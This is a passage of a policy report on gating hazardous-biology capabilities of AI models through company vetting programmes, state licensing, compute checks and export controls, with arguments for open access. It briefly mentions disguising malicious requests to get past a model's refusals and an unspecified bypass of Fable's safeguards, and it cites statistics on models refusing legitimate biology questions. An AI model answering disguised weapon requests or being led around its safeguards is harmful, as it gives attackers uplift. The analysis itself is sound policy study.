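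The larger difference is which questions the model will answer. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but still trained it to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. So a virologist probably gained more from having fewer questions refused than from any extra knowledge the model had.

OpenAI also ran GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without the automated monitors it uses on its flagship models, which can block a potentially unsafe answer in real time. It described trusted access as the model's "primary safeguard". This approach relies more heavily on vetting than Feldman and colleagues' scheme, which can also hold back a suspicious output for review. If a dishonest scientist at an approved organisation disguised a malicious request well enough that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answered it, the scientist would receive the answer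 before anyone reviewed it.

After granting access, OpenAI reviews how customers use the model by combining automatic classifiers with signals about the account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, review by specialists. It looks for signs of weapons work, hacking and unauthorised access, and for use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. Feldman and colleagues' mitochondria example relies on the same kind of check. OpenAI also watches for organisations that stop maintaining the required controls or change who uses the model.

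OpenAI can respond to a suspicious pattern by asking questions, adding monitoring, narrowing access or requiring the customer to fix a security problem before deciding whether to revoke access. This is fairer than automatic exclusion and suits a field in which unusual requests are often innocent. The system card doesn't define how far a customer can drift from the approved purpose, so a laboratory can't tell in advance when a new line of work will trigger a review.

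OpenAI calls vetting and monitoring its primary safeguards, but their effectiveness is hard to judge. The card covers ten evaluations of what the model can do, and none of how well the vetting detects a false application or how quickly the monitoring detects an approved user who starts misusing the model.

### Tiers, sponsored projects and university laboratories

OpenAI later divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers of access, and its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the rules in force in November 2026. The lower tier, Discovery, is for everyday scientific work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. The higher tier, Research, is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI decides which tier an applicant qualifies for, and a Discovery customer needs another review to move up.

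Discovery users, the less trusted group, get an older, weaker model with its own safeguards. In most proposals for tiered access, more dangerous models require heavier checks. OpenAI follows this pattern when it reviews applications, but after approval it monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. This makes sense if the extra review of Research applicants reliably identifies trustworthy organisations. It offers less protection against misuse by those organisations' own staff, who have the most capable model and lighter monitoring.

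Both tiers cover only internal work by authorised people. Customers can't build GPT-Rosalind into products for outsiders or share their login details. Otherwise, a single approved company could give thousands of unvetted people access to the model's abilities.

In May, OpenAI added a sponsored route, Rosalind Biodefense, for developers of defensive tools, including software for detecting outbreaks early, modelling epidemics and screening orders for synthetic DNA. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders by what a sequence is likely to do, which could help catch novel designs that comparison with known pathogens misses. Under OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, qualified applicants from any country can apply for free use of the model through its API (the interface through which other software sends it requests).

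At the same time, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US and allied government bodies with public-health or biodefence missions. Other early partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is studying medical countermeasures, and CEPI, an international coalition that develops vaccines against epidemic diseases. These organisations would be easy to recognise as legitimate under almost any scheme, so their approval is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles an unfamiliar applicant.

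Laboratories at US universities can seek access to GPT-Rosalind through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which has separate eligibility and verification requirements. The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the laboratory, applies and then controls who may use the model. OpenAI offers free seats under the plan but no API access, so a laboratory can't use the API to connect GPT-Rosalind to its own software. The privacy arrangements for enterprise customers don't automatically apply to the plan.

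### How Anthropic opened Mythos to biologists

Anthropic was much stricter at first. It sells its most capable models in two versions, Claude Fable for anyone and Claude Mythos for vetted customers only. When it launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests had shown the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning help they couldn't find elsewhere.

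When a classifier detects restricted biology in a request, it sends the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model that may still answer it. Anthropic narrowed the filter in August so that it interfered less with health and educational questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus. Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised to fix this through trusted access.

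Anthropic's idea of allowing exemptions from its classifiers predates the Life Sciences Verification Program. *Section 2*, an outside summary of an April 2026 Anthropic system card, lists access controls for such exemptions among the safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons. The program gave access for biologists a name and its own application.

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. When Fable 5.1 came out, the trade publication R&D World described the programme as invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, life scientists could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards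 that are more permissive for biology.

OpenAI's licence covers GPT-Rosalind, a model with extra training, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's approval therefore changes which of the model's existing abilities a scientist can use. The effect depends on the scientist's subject. On a general benchmark of scientific tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A physicist would hardly notice the difference, which would be much clearer to a virologist whose questions mostly go to another model.

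Access to Opus with looser safeguards may also be more useful than it sounds. In Anthropic's tests of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards, close to the 85.1% of Mythos 5.2. On this task, at least, the safeguards probably matter more to a working scientist than the choice between the two models.

Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It is developing an alternative that would automatically monitor prompts and answers while they stay in the customer's systems. On its page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic doesn't specify what a life-science applicant must prove, how long approval lasts or what would end it. OpenAI's conditions are easier to examine because the company has published a contract and a detailed system card online.

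A company's approval doesn't guarantee continued access. Mythos 5 was unavailable to customers for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government approved this and lifted export controls on the model. A laboratory that relied on Mythos for its research could have lost access without breaking any rule.

Vetted access for cybersecurity follows the same pattern, because the skills that help a defender find a software flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, all of which include the company's most capable models. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work.

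### A virology group applies

Suppose eight scientists at an American university study how influenza's surface proteins change to escape antibodies. They want a model to help them decide which variants a new vaccine should cover. Their questions fall in the middle band of Marshall and colleagues' proposal, under which models would answer such questions only for verified researchers.

If the university has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the head of the group applies through its administrator or account team. Otherwise, the head of the group applies under the Academic Plan. OpenAI doesn't extend an approval to everyone with an email address at the same university, so the group can't rely on access already granted to the medical school, for example.

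On the enterprise route, someone authorised to represent the university verifies the organisation, describes the research and its intended use, and submits the application. OpenAI reviews it and chooses the group's access tier. The Discovery tier would let the group analyse published sequences and plan routine experiments, while work on how a virus escapes immunity might need the Research tier.

If OpenAI approves the application, a verified owner or administrator of the university's account must accept the terms and prices and authorise activation. An administrator then gives the approved scientists access to the model and should leave it off for everyone else. GPT-6 Rosalind Research starts with a two-week preview for administrators, during which it is off by default. These steps mean that joining the university's workspace isn't enough to get the model.

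The approval covers the group's internal work. A collaborator at another university couldn't borrow a login from the group and would have to get access through their own institution. If the group later switched from influenza to a different virus, it would be wise to tell OpenAI, which monitors for material changes in the approved use.

Trusted Access for Biology Research might be enough if the group mainly wants fewer refusals from a general model. But someone has to sign on behalf of the university, and the group needs the insider-risk controls that OpenAI asks about. A large pharmaceutical company probably has a security department that can name someone responsible for insider threats. In an eight-person laboratory, the obvious candidate is the head of the group, who would then have to monitor their own use as well as everyone else's. A central university office could do this more credibly,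 if it were willing.

With Anthropic, the same scientist might begin with the free and discounted subscriptions that the company announced for researchers in August. They must verify that they lead a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution, and can then add its members. This verification proves that they are a scientist but doesn't let them use the models for restricted biology. Anthropic limited biologists and chemists on the plan to Opus-class models, and Fable continued to block professional biology questions.

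To use Mythos, the group would have to go through the Life Sciences Verification Program. It could not simply have applied in August, but by November it could. If Anthropic approved the group, its members could ask the more capable model about antibody escape with less interference from the filters. Anthropic would retain their data for 30 days by default.

The table sets out the main differences between the programmes as of November 2026.

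| Programme | Who may apply | What approval gives | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed dual-use answers | Weapons-related output stays blocked; close monitoring |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose research fits their mission | Mainline models for approved biology | Only the uses in the application; problems reported within 24 hours |
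| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Eligible organisations worldwide | Rosalind 5.5 for everyday research | Its own safeguards; stricter monitoring than Research |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations that OpenAI finds eligible for the higher tier | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Internal work by approved users only |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind, with complimentary seats | No API access |
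| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified developers of defensive tools worldwide | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API | Defensive projects with a clear public benefit |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science organisations | Mythos 5.2, plus Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | 30-day data retention by default for Mythos |

### Refusals, appeals and missing figures

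OpenAI tells rejected GPT-Rosalind applicants to follow the instructions in their decision notice, or to contact support if the next step is unclear, and warns that reapplying doesn't guarantee approval. Neither this guidance nor the contract for Trusted Access for Biology Research sets out a right of appeal or a deadline for a decision. OpenAI can also end an organisation's access at its own discretion.

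The company may have good reasons to keep some details of a rejection private, since a dishonest applicant could learn from them what to change. But an honest laboratory might have been rejected only because a document was missing or the reviewer didn't recognise its institution, and it needs to know which.

OpenAI's application pages and its June system card also give no figures for applications, approvals, refusals or revocations. When Anthropic announced its first participants, it didn't say how many there were. A high approval rate could mean either that most applicants were suitable or that the checks were weak, but refusal rates by country and type of institution would help to show whether the programmes favour large, well-known organisations. The number of revocations, with the reasons for them, would show whether the companies ever use their power to revoke access.

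## The case for a licence backed by the state

Under OpenAI's terms, a rejected laboratory cannot appeal to anyone outside the company, and a customer OpenAI expels can still apply to Anthropic. Both problems arise because each company controls access only to its own models. A public authority could set one standard for every provider, hear appeals and prosecute people who lie to get access. Neither the United States nor the European Union has created such a licence for hazardous science, so the evidence comes from older licensing schemes and from a few weeks in June 2026 when the US government directly controlled access to two language models.

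### What a company can't offer

At present, the influenza group from the previous section would have to apply separately to each company, under different rules. A licence that every provider recognised would let the group go through the checks once. State backing could also help providers that vet their users. They lose some customers to rivals that don't, and a legal duty on all providers to vet would remove much of that disadvantage. The duty would not cover providers outside the state's reach, or open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

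The state can also punish people more severely. A company can ban a user and call the police, but lying on its application form may be only a breach of contract. A statute could make it a crime to get access under a false identity, and could allow fines for providers that skip the checks.

Banking offers some evidence that such fines change how firms behave. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe how American regulators left the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive, and the record on money laundering shows that more reports don't necessarily mean less crime.

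Governments have information that companies lack. OpenAI can check an applicant against public sanctions lists, but it can't find out whether an intelligence service has been watching them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) agrees that classified intelligence and weapons expertise are government assets. But she warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use them for testing models don't yet exist in usable form, and that sharing the intelligence may be harder than gathering it. Using that intelligence to vet users would raise the same difficulty.

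Companies may not be able to make up for this by pooling what they know. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share a list of banned users, but Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law may restrict competitors from exchanging information about customers. They ask the government to publish guidance on what is allowed. A public licensing body could hold the list itself.

Due process is probably the best argument for a statute, which could require written reasons for a refusal, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal to a court. A biologist whose career depends on a model might reasonably want more protection than OpenAI's terms offer. However, due process is harder to provide when a refusal relies on classified information. Officials may be unable to tell the scientist why they refused, and an appeal is hard to win against evidence that the applicant can't see.

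### A driver's licence for AI

In 2024 a group of AI safety course participants proposed an "AI driver's licence" for everyone who uses advanced AI, including people with no connection to science. Applicants would take an online course on using AI ethically and safely, pass an exam and show valid identification. The group estimated that this would take five to 12 hours in total. It wanted to keep the price low, perhaps with a government subsidy at first, and it preferred a permanent licence unless new models made retraining necessary.

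An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would write the requirements. Independent organisations would run the courses and issue the licences, and national governments would audit these organisations. Companies offering advanced models would have to check that each user held a licence. Both users and companies would face penalties for breaking the rules.

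The group considered separate classes of licence, like those for cars and lorries, but chose a single class because categories of AI go out of date quickly. It suggested requiring the licence for whatever the EU's AI Act treats as "high risk". This fits scientific misuse poorly because the Act applies that label mainly by a system's purpose, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. Someone might therefore need a licence to rank CVs but not to ask a general chatbot about viruses.

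The choice of checks is also odd for a scheme against malicious use. The group compared driving licences, which test competence, with Swiss firearm licences, which depend on background checks. It rejected background checks because they would make the licence slower, more expensive and less popular. The result is closer to a driving licence. Like the test Tang and colleagues proposed, it might prevent harm done through ignorance but would hardly hinder an attacker.

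The licence would still create a register of users, which might help investigators after an incident. The group kept the requirements light partly because it worried that expensive or cumbersome rules could push AI use into a black market or into countries without a licence, as licensing has done in other industries. But requirements that hundreds of millions of people would tolerate may not stop the few who would misuse the models, so a licence for hazardous biology would work better if it covered far fewer people and required more thorough checks.

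### Treating language models as dual-use research

Another proposal would put language models under the kind of oversight that governments developed for "dual-use research of concern", meaning the dual-use research that people could most directly misuse. This oversight grew out of arguments over specific experiments. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and a few years later two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The US government later paused funding for some such research and lifted the pause in 2017, when it had a new system for reviewing projects.

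US biosecurity advisers had already drawn up seven categories of experiment that deserve special attention, and the proposal adapts these for generative AI. Developers would test whether their models could be deliberately abused and publish the results. Independent testers would try to provoke unintentional harm. Developers, the companies that build on their models, and end users would share responsibility under agreed rules, so that the original developer didn't take all the blame for what others later did with a model.

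This approach would mainly tell developers what to examine before release, and it could begin with voluntary commitments. It would not license users. Its supporters concede that enforcement is a more basic problem, because governments enforce dual-use rules largely through research funding, whereas private investors pay for most large language models. An agency therefore cannot put pressure on OpenAI by threatening to withdraw a grant, as it can with a university.

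In their rules for biology, the advisers asked scientists to judge which harmful scenarios were credible or plausible across many kinds of damage, and few laboratories could do this routinely. A reviewer deciding whether a virologist may use a model needs more clearly worded criteria.

Funders could still set conditions for the people who use models. Public money pays for much university biology, and a funder could require grant holders to use a model's hazardous abilities only through an approved access scheme. That would cover the scientists who are easiest to find, but not private companies or people working alone.

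### From vials to queries

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. He was convicted of wire fraud, because possessing the bacteria wasn't a crime. Congress tightened the rules on shipping pathogens the following year, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended them to possession and use. The resulting Federal Select Agent Program is probably the closest existing model for a state licence in hazardous biology.

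The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the programme, which covers a list of several dozen dangerous microbes and toxins. An institution that wants to hold a listed agent registers with the government and says which agents it will keep, in which rooms, for what work and with which staff. It appoints a "responsible official", who has the authority to enforce the rules and answers to the government if people break them. Inspectors visit, sometimes without warning, and the institution must renew its registration at least every three years.

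Each scientist also needs personal approval, which also lasts for up to three years. The FBI checks their fingerprints and records for anything that legally bars them, including serious criminal convictions, illegal drug use and involvement with terrorist groups. For the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola virus, the institution must assess the scientist's suitability before granting access and keep watching for problems afterwards. A laboratory needs government authorisation to send an agent to another laboratory, and must report a theft or loss immediately. Someone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registration can go to prison.

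Most of the rules about people would transfer easily to language models. A university could register once, name a responsible official and send its virologists for federal checks, and every provider could then accept the result. Providers could accept existing select-agent approvals straight away. OpenAI already asks its customers to name somebody who watches for insider threats. Under a state scheme, that person would answer to a regulator as well as to the provider, and would have some legal backing if a senior professor ignored them.

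But relying on those approvals alone would exclude many legitimate users. A scientist who only analyses sequences on a computer has no vials to register. The list includes the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus but not ordinary seasonal influenza, so the group studying antibody escape might have no approval to show.

The rules about vials are much harder to adapt. An inspector can compare a freezer with its inventory, and a missing tube is a sign that something has gone wrong. Copying a model's answer leaves nothing missing for an inspector to find. A laboratory can also get permission for a shipment days in advance, whereas a scientist may ask a model 50 questions in a morning. The state would have to approve a person for a category of work and leave the provider to match each question to that category. Inspectors would have to check usage records.

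The two schemes also differ in what they control. The Select Agent Program controls organisms and toxins, but not most information about them. Anyone can download the genome of the Ebola virus from a public database. Requiring a state licence to ask a model about Ebola would regulate explanations more strictly than the published facts behind them. This might be justified if the model helps with practical steps that a novice couldn't work out from the literature, but then the state should license only that kind of help, not the whole subject.

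Even for vials, federal checks can miss an insider with legitimate access. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who died in 2008 before any trial. He had a real job, relevant expertise and an approved purpose for working with anthrax, which are what an access scheme looks for. Checks on people's records would stop somebody like Harris more reliably than somebody like Ivins, who would probably need a language model less.

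### Checking who rents the computers

Egan and Heim apply customer checks earlier, when a developer rents the computing power to train a model. They would require cloud companies to identify any customer whose project exceeds a set number of calculations. They suggest starting the threshold at roughly the number used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of customers would reach it in 2023.

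A cloud company would verify the customer's directors and real owners, ask what the computing is for and watch for use that doesn't match the answer. It would report customers who matched a government-defined high-risk profile. It wouldn't need to read their code or data, because it already bills by the hour for each chip and can calculate the total computing used from that. Egan and Heim expect some customers to split a large project among several accounts or providers, much as bank customers split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

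These checks would hardly ever affect someone who only asks a model questions, and Egan and Heim deliberately exclude the computing used to run models. They also acknowledge that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing much computing power. The researchers who restored some of Evo 2's missing knowledge of human viruses trained an existing model a little further, a far smaller job than building GPT-4. Checks at the cloud company might therefore stop someone from secretly training a frontier model to avoid a user licence, but not from altering one they had downloaded.

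In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader rule. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, partly to stop foreign attackers from using US computers to train large AI models. The department could also have restricted particular customers' access. It had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the part on AI training.

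Customer checks have since appeared mainly in rules about exporting chips. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 included a warning for cloud companies that helped foreign firms train certain models, but the Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient runs "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users.

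The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies getting round chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

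So data centres now have good reason to find out who owns their customers. But the rule is meant to limit China's access to computing power and depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it doesn't distinguish an American vaccine company from an American front company.

### Releasing a model and using one

Most arguments about "AI licensing" in 2026 concerned whether a company may release a model, so current law is easy to misread. A country could license developers to release models without licensing users, or the reverse.

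Congress could, for example, let companies release any model but require checks on people who want to use its most hazardous biological capabilities. It could also require every model to be tested before release, then let anyone with an email address use it.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, is mostly about the release of models. It sets up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their ability to carry out advanced cyber operations, not on their biological capabilities.

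The order's section on releasing models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory government licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, from an unnamed source, that the White House adviser David Sacks and the economic official Ryan Baasch pushed for this language. The disclaimer doesn't mention use, but that omission doesn't give the government power to license users. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to create that power.

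The order gives officials a small part in choosing users. They can help developers select the trusted partners who get early access, and agencies are supposed to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These provisions are the closest the order comes to government approval of users, but they are voluntary and meant for cyber defence.

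Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict access without a licensing law by ordering Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens, so it switched off both models for everyone.

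On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. For those four days, the US came close to having a state licence for using a language model, although the government gave permission to Anthropic rather than to the users. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

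The legal basis was doubtful. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an "export", since export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also objects that the department's letter required a licence for the two models themselves and didn't identify any particular controlled information that a foreign user would receive.

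Other bills focus on developers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have the government license private auditors to check AI companies' safety claims. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, the bill would require an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even during development. The two representatives' draft Great American AI Act also provides for such auditors. Sexton objects that neither text requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model is safe enough for the public.

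State laws in California, New York and Illinois also place their main duties on developers. OpenAI wants Congress to turn these laws into a national standard and then override the state versions. It also proposes compulsory government testing before release, but Khan notes that the testers couldn't block a model and the developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

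The EU's AI Act goes further than US federal law, but it too regulates developers. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons, and must report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. A company could therefore adopt an access scheme to help meet its duties, but the Act doesn't require scientists to have a licence. China comes closer to regulating users. It requires providers of some generative AI services to verify users' identities, but not to judge their competence or purpose.

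| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main target | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Voluntary testing before release | Officials can help choose early users |
| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Access by foreign nationals | Everyone lost access; vetted users regained Mythos first |
| US data-centre rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Advanced chips | Data centres need to know some customers' owners |
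| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Developers and their auditors | No user licence |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026 | Foreign remote access to controlled technology | Could require export licences for some foreign access |
| EU AI Act | Fines available since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models | Vetting is one optional safeguard |

### What could go wrong with a public licence

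The June order is awkward for supporters of state licensing because it had most of the faults they find in company vetting and affected far more people. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards to find software flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access.

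Sexton suspects that the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic may have influenced the decision, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and received no such order. He can't show that it did, but this kind of suspicion is hard to dispel when a government doesn't explain itself. A future administration could also use a register of licensed scientists to punish universities it disliked.

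Sexton and Anthropic both conclude from the episode that the government needs a clearer statutory process, and Anthropic still thinks the state should be able to block unsafe releases. A user licence arguably needs at least as much protection. Officials should have to give reasons and meet a deadline, and an independent tribunal should be able to overrule them.

Agencies may also be too slow. Sexton says that developers release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million, and he wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. Slowness is less of a problem for licensing users than for approving models, because a virologist's identity and employer don't change whenever a new model comes out. The Select Agent Program can approve a person for up to three years.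 The list of abilities that need a licence would still go out of date quickly, so the regulator would need a way to revise it without reopening every approval.

The licensing office would also have to decide what to do when it misses the deadline for deciding an application. If it approved the application automatically, an attacker could gain access by applying while the office was overwhelmed. Automatic refusal would deny scientists access because of the office's own backlog. Temporary access to the less hazardous abilities might be a tolerable compromise.

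Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body that regulates it, is harder to prevent. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the companies with the most technical knowledge. Expensive audits could also keep small developers out of the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would have a conflict of interest because the AI companies would pay them. With user licences, large universities might press for requirements that they already met and smaller laboratories couldn't afford. Khan recommends public consultation on changes to binding rules, though this helps only if the smaller laboratories have time to take part. Khan also suggests that the government could run the assessments itself while there are only about five frontier developers.

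Many scientists' deeper objection will be that the state should not decide who may ask a question. The German and Austrian constitutions protect freedom of research, and American courts are suspicious of any rule that makes people get permission before they speak. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code, challenged the rule, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel found it unconstitutional. The panel objected that officials had too much discretion and that the rule lacked proper safeguards, such as firm time limits and review by a court. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before they did.

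Asking a company's model for help is not quite the same as publishing code, and a court might treat it differently. Companies already refuse some dangerous requests, but when Anthropic refuses, another company can still answer. A state licence would forbid both from answering, so the law would have to define the restricted help narrowly. Restricting laboratory troubleshooting for a few dangerous pathogens might be defensible, but restricting all help with virology would not be.

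A national licence also applies in only one country. An American scheme could exclude a careful scientist in Kenya who has no American institution to vouch for them, while a less careful scientist there could use a non-American model with no checks. If countries run different schemes, one international project might have to apply for several licences. Khan warns that even within the US, Congress could override state laws years before the federal replacement is ready.

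Egan and Heim look to banking for a solution. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, sets common standards that countries write into their own laws. It also names countries that fall short, so that banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with more caution. An equivalent body for AI could let countries recognise one another's licences, which would help the scientist in Kenya. It would have much less influence over a country that preferred to let its companies publish model weights.

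## The case for open access

Many scientists want companies to keep publishing model weights. They argue that research needs tools anyone can inspect, rerun and keep, and that restricting access favours rich institutions and a few companies. They also think wide access helps the people who defend against outbreaks. Some oppose any check on users, while others mainly object to letting AI companies run the checks.

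### Tools that scientists can inspect, rerun and keep

Arthur Spirling, a political and data scientist at New York University, made the scientific case for open access early in the chatbot boom. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, he complained that outsiders can't examine a closed model or find out which documents it was trained on, and that its owner can change the training data or the business model at any time. He thought this threatened research ethics and reproducibility (whether other scientists can repeat a study and get the same result). He wanted researchers to build their own models together, as more than 1,000 volunteers had done with the company Hugging Face to create BLOOM.

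Hosted models change without warning. Marshall and colleagues asked four of them the same hazardous biology questions in May 2026 and again on 2 July. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same. A laboratory that built an analysis on Gemini in May might have found in July that one step no longer worked, even though the model had the same name.

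A laboratory that downloads a model's weights can keep the exact file and give it to anyone who wants to repeat the work. The answers may still vary, because models usually generate text partly at random, but the laboratory controls the settings and can record them. Even a scientist licensed to use a hosted model can't stop the provider from altering or retiring it. The provider could promise to keep a fixed version available for several years, though it would probably want to reserve the right to change the safeguards.

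Publishing a model's weights helps less with inspection. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, explain that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also calls for the code and, where possible, the training data. Very few models meet this definition. Someone who has only the weights can run experiments on the model but may not be able to tell whether it solved a problem or the answer was in its training data.

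Licensing could also concentrate power, because whoever approves users influences which research gets done. Access can end abruptly, as it did for Mythos 5 in June, whereas nobody can take back a model that a laboratory has downloaded. But the largest open-weight models need expensive computers, so a small group will often rent access to one from a hosting company. The group still depends on a company, but it can switch to another that hosts the same model. For such a group, competition between hosts may be the main benefit of open weights.

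### Objections to gates and to gatekeepers

The June 2026 essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* comes close to opposing all access restrictions. It argues that restrictions should rest on data and careful study, not on an imagined catastrophe. It adds that, because Chinese models exist, rules would delay access to frontier abilities by less than a year.

Some evidence supports the essay. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models produced no statistically significant overall improvement in novices' performance on virology-related laboratory work. But the models seemed to help with some individual steps, and so many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. We also can't infer much from it about the models of late 2026. Waiting for conclusive data is risky because the most conclusive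 evidence would be an attack. Restricting access also has some value if governments use the delay to prepare. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at about four months, which is enough time to fix some weaknesses but not to build a vaccine factory.

Other critics accept that biosecurity matters but object to who is making the rules. Marrogi (2026) argues in *America Can't Afford AI Biosecurity Theater* that the way frontier AI companies are pushing for legislation harms the biotech industry. Spirling also objected mainly to dependence on companies. A public licensing body with published rules and an independent appeals process might satisfy critics who distrust OpenAI's judgement, but it would make matters worse for those who think no scientist should need permission to ask a question.

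The argument from defence supports wide access regardless of who approves users. Outbreaks can start anywhere, so nobody knows in advance which hospital or public-health laboratory will need help first. A scheme that takes three weeks to approve a hospital does little to help it in the first week of an outbreak. Programmes for defenders, such as Rosalind Biodefense, help only those who applied before the emergency or can get approved quickly.

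However, wide access also helps attackers, and helping both sides equally may not leave everyone as safe as before. Besides knowledge, defenders need clinical trials, factories and hospital beds, which a model can't supply. The argument for wide access is most convincing for uses such as diagnosis and detecting outbreaks, where better information is useful immediately and gives an attacker relatively little.

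### What refusals cost biologists

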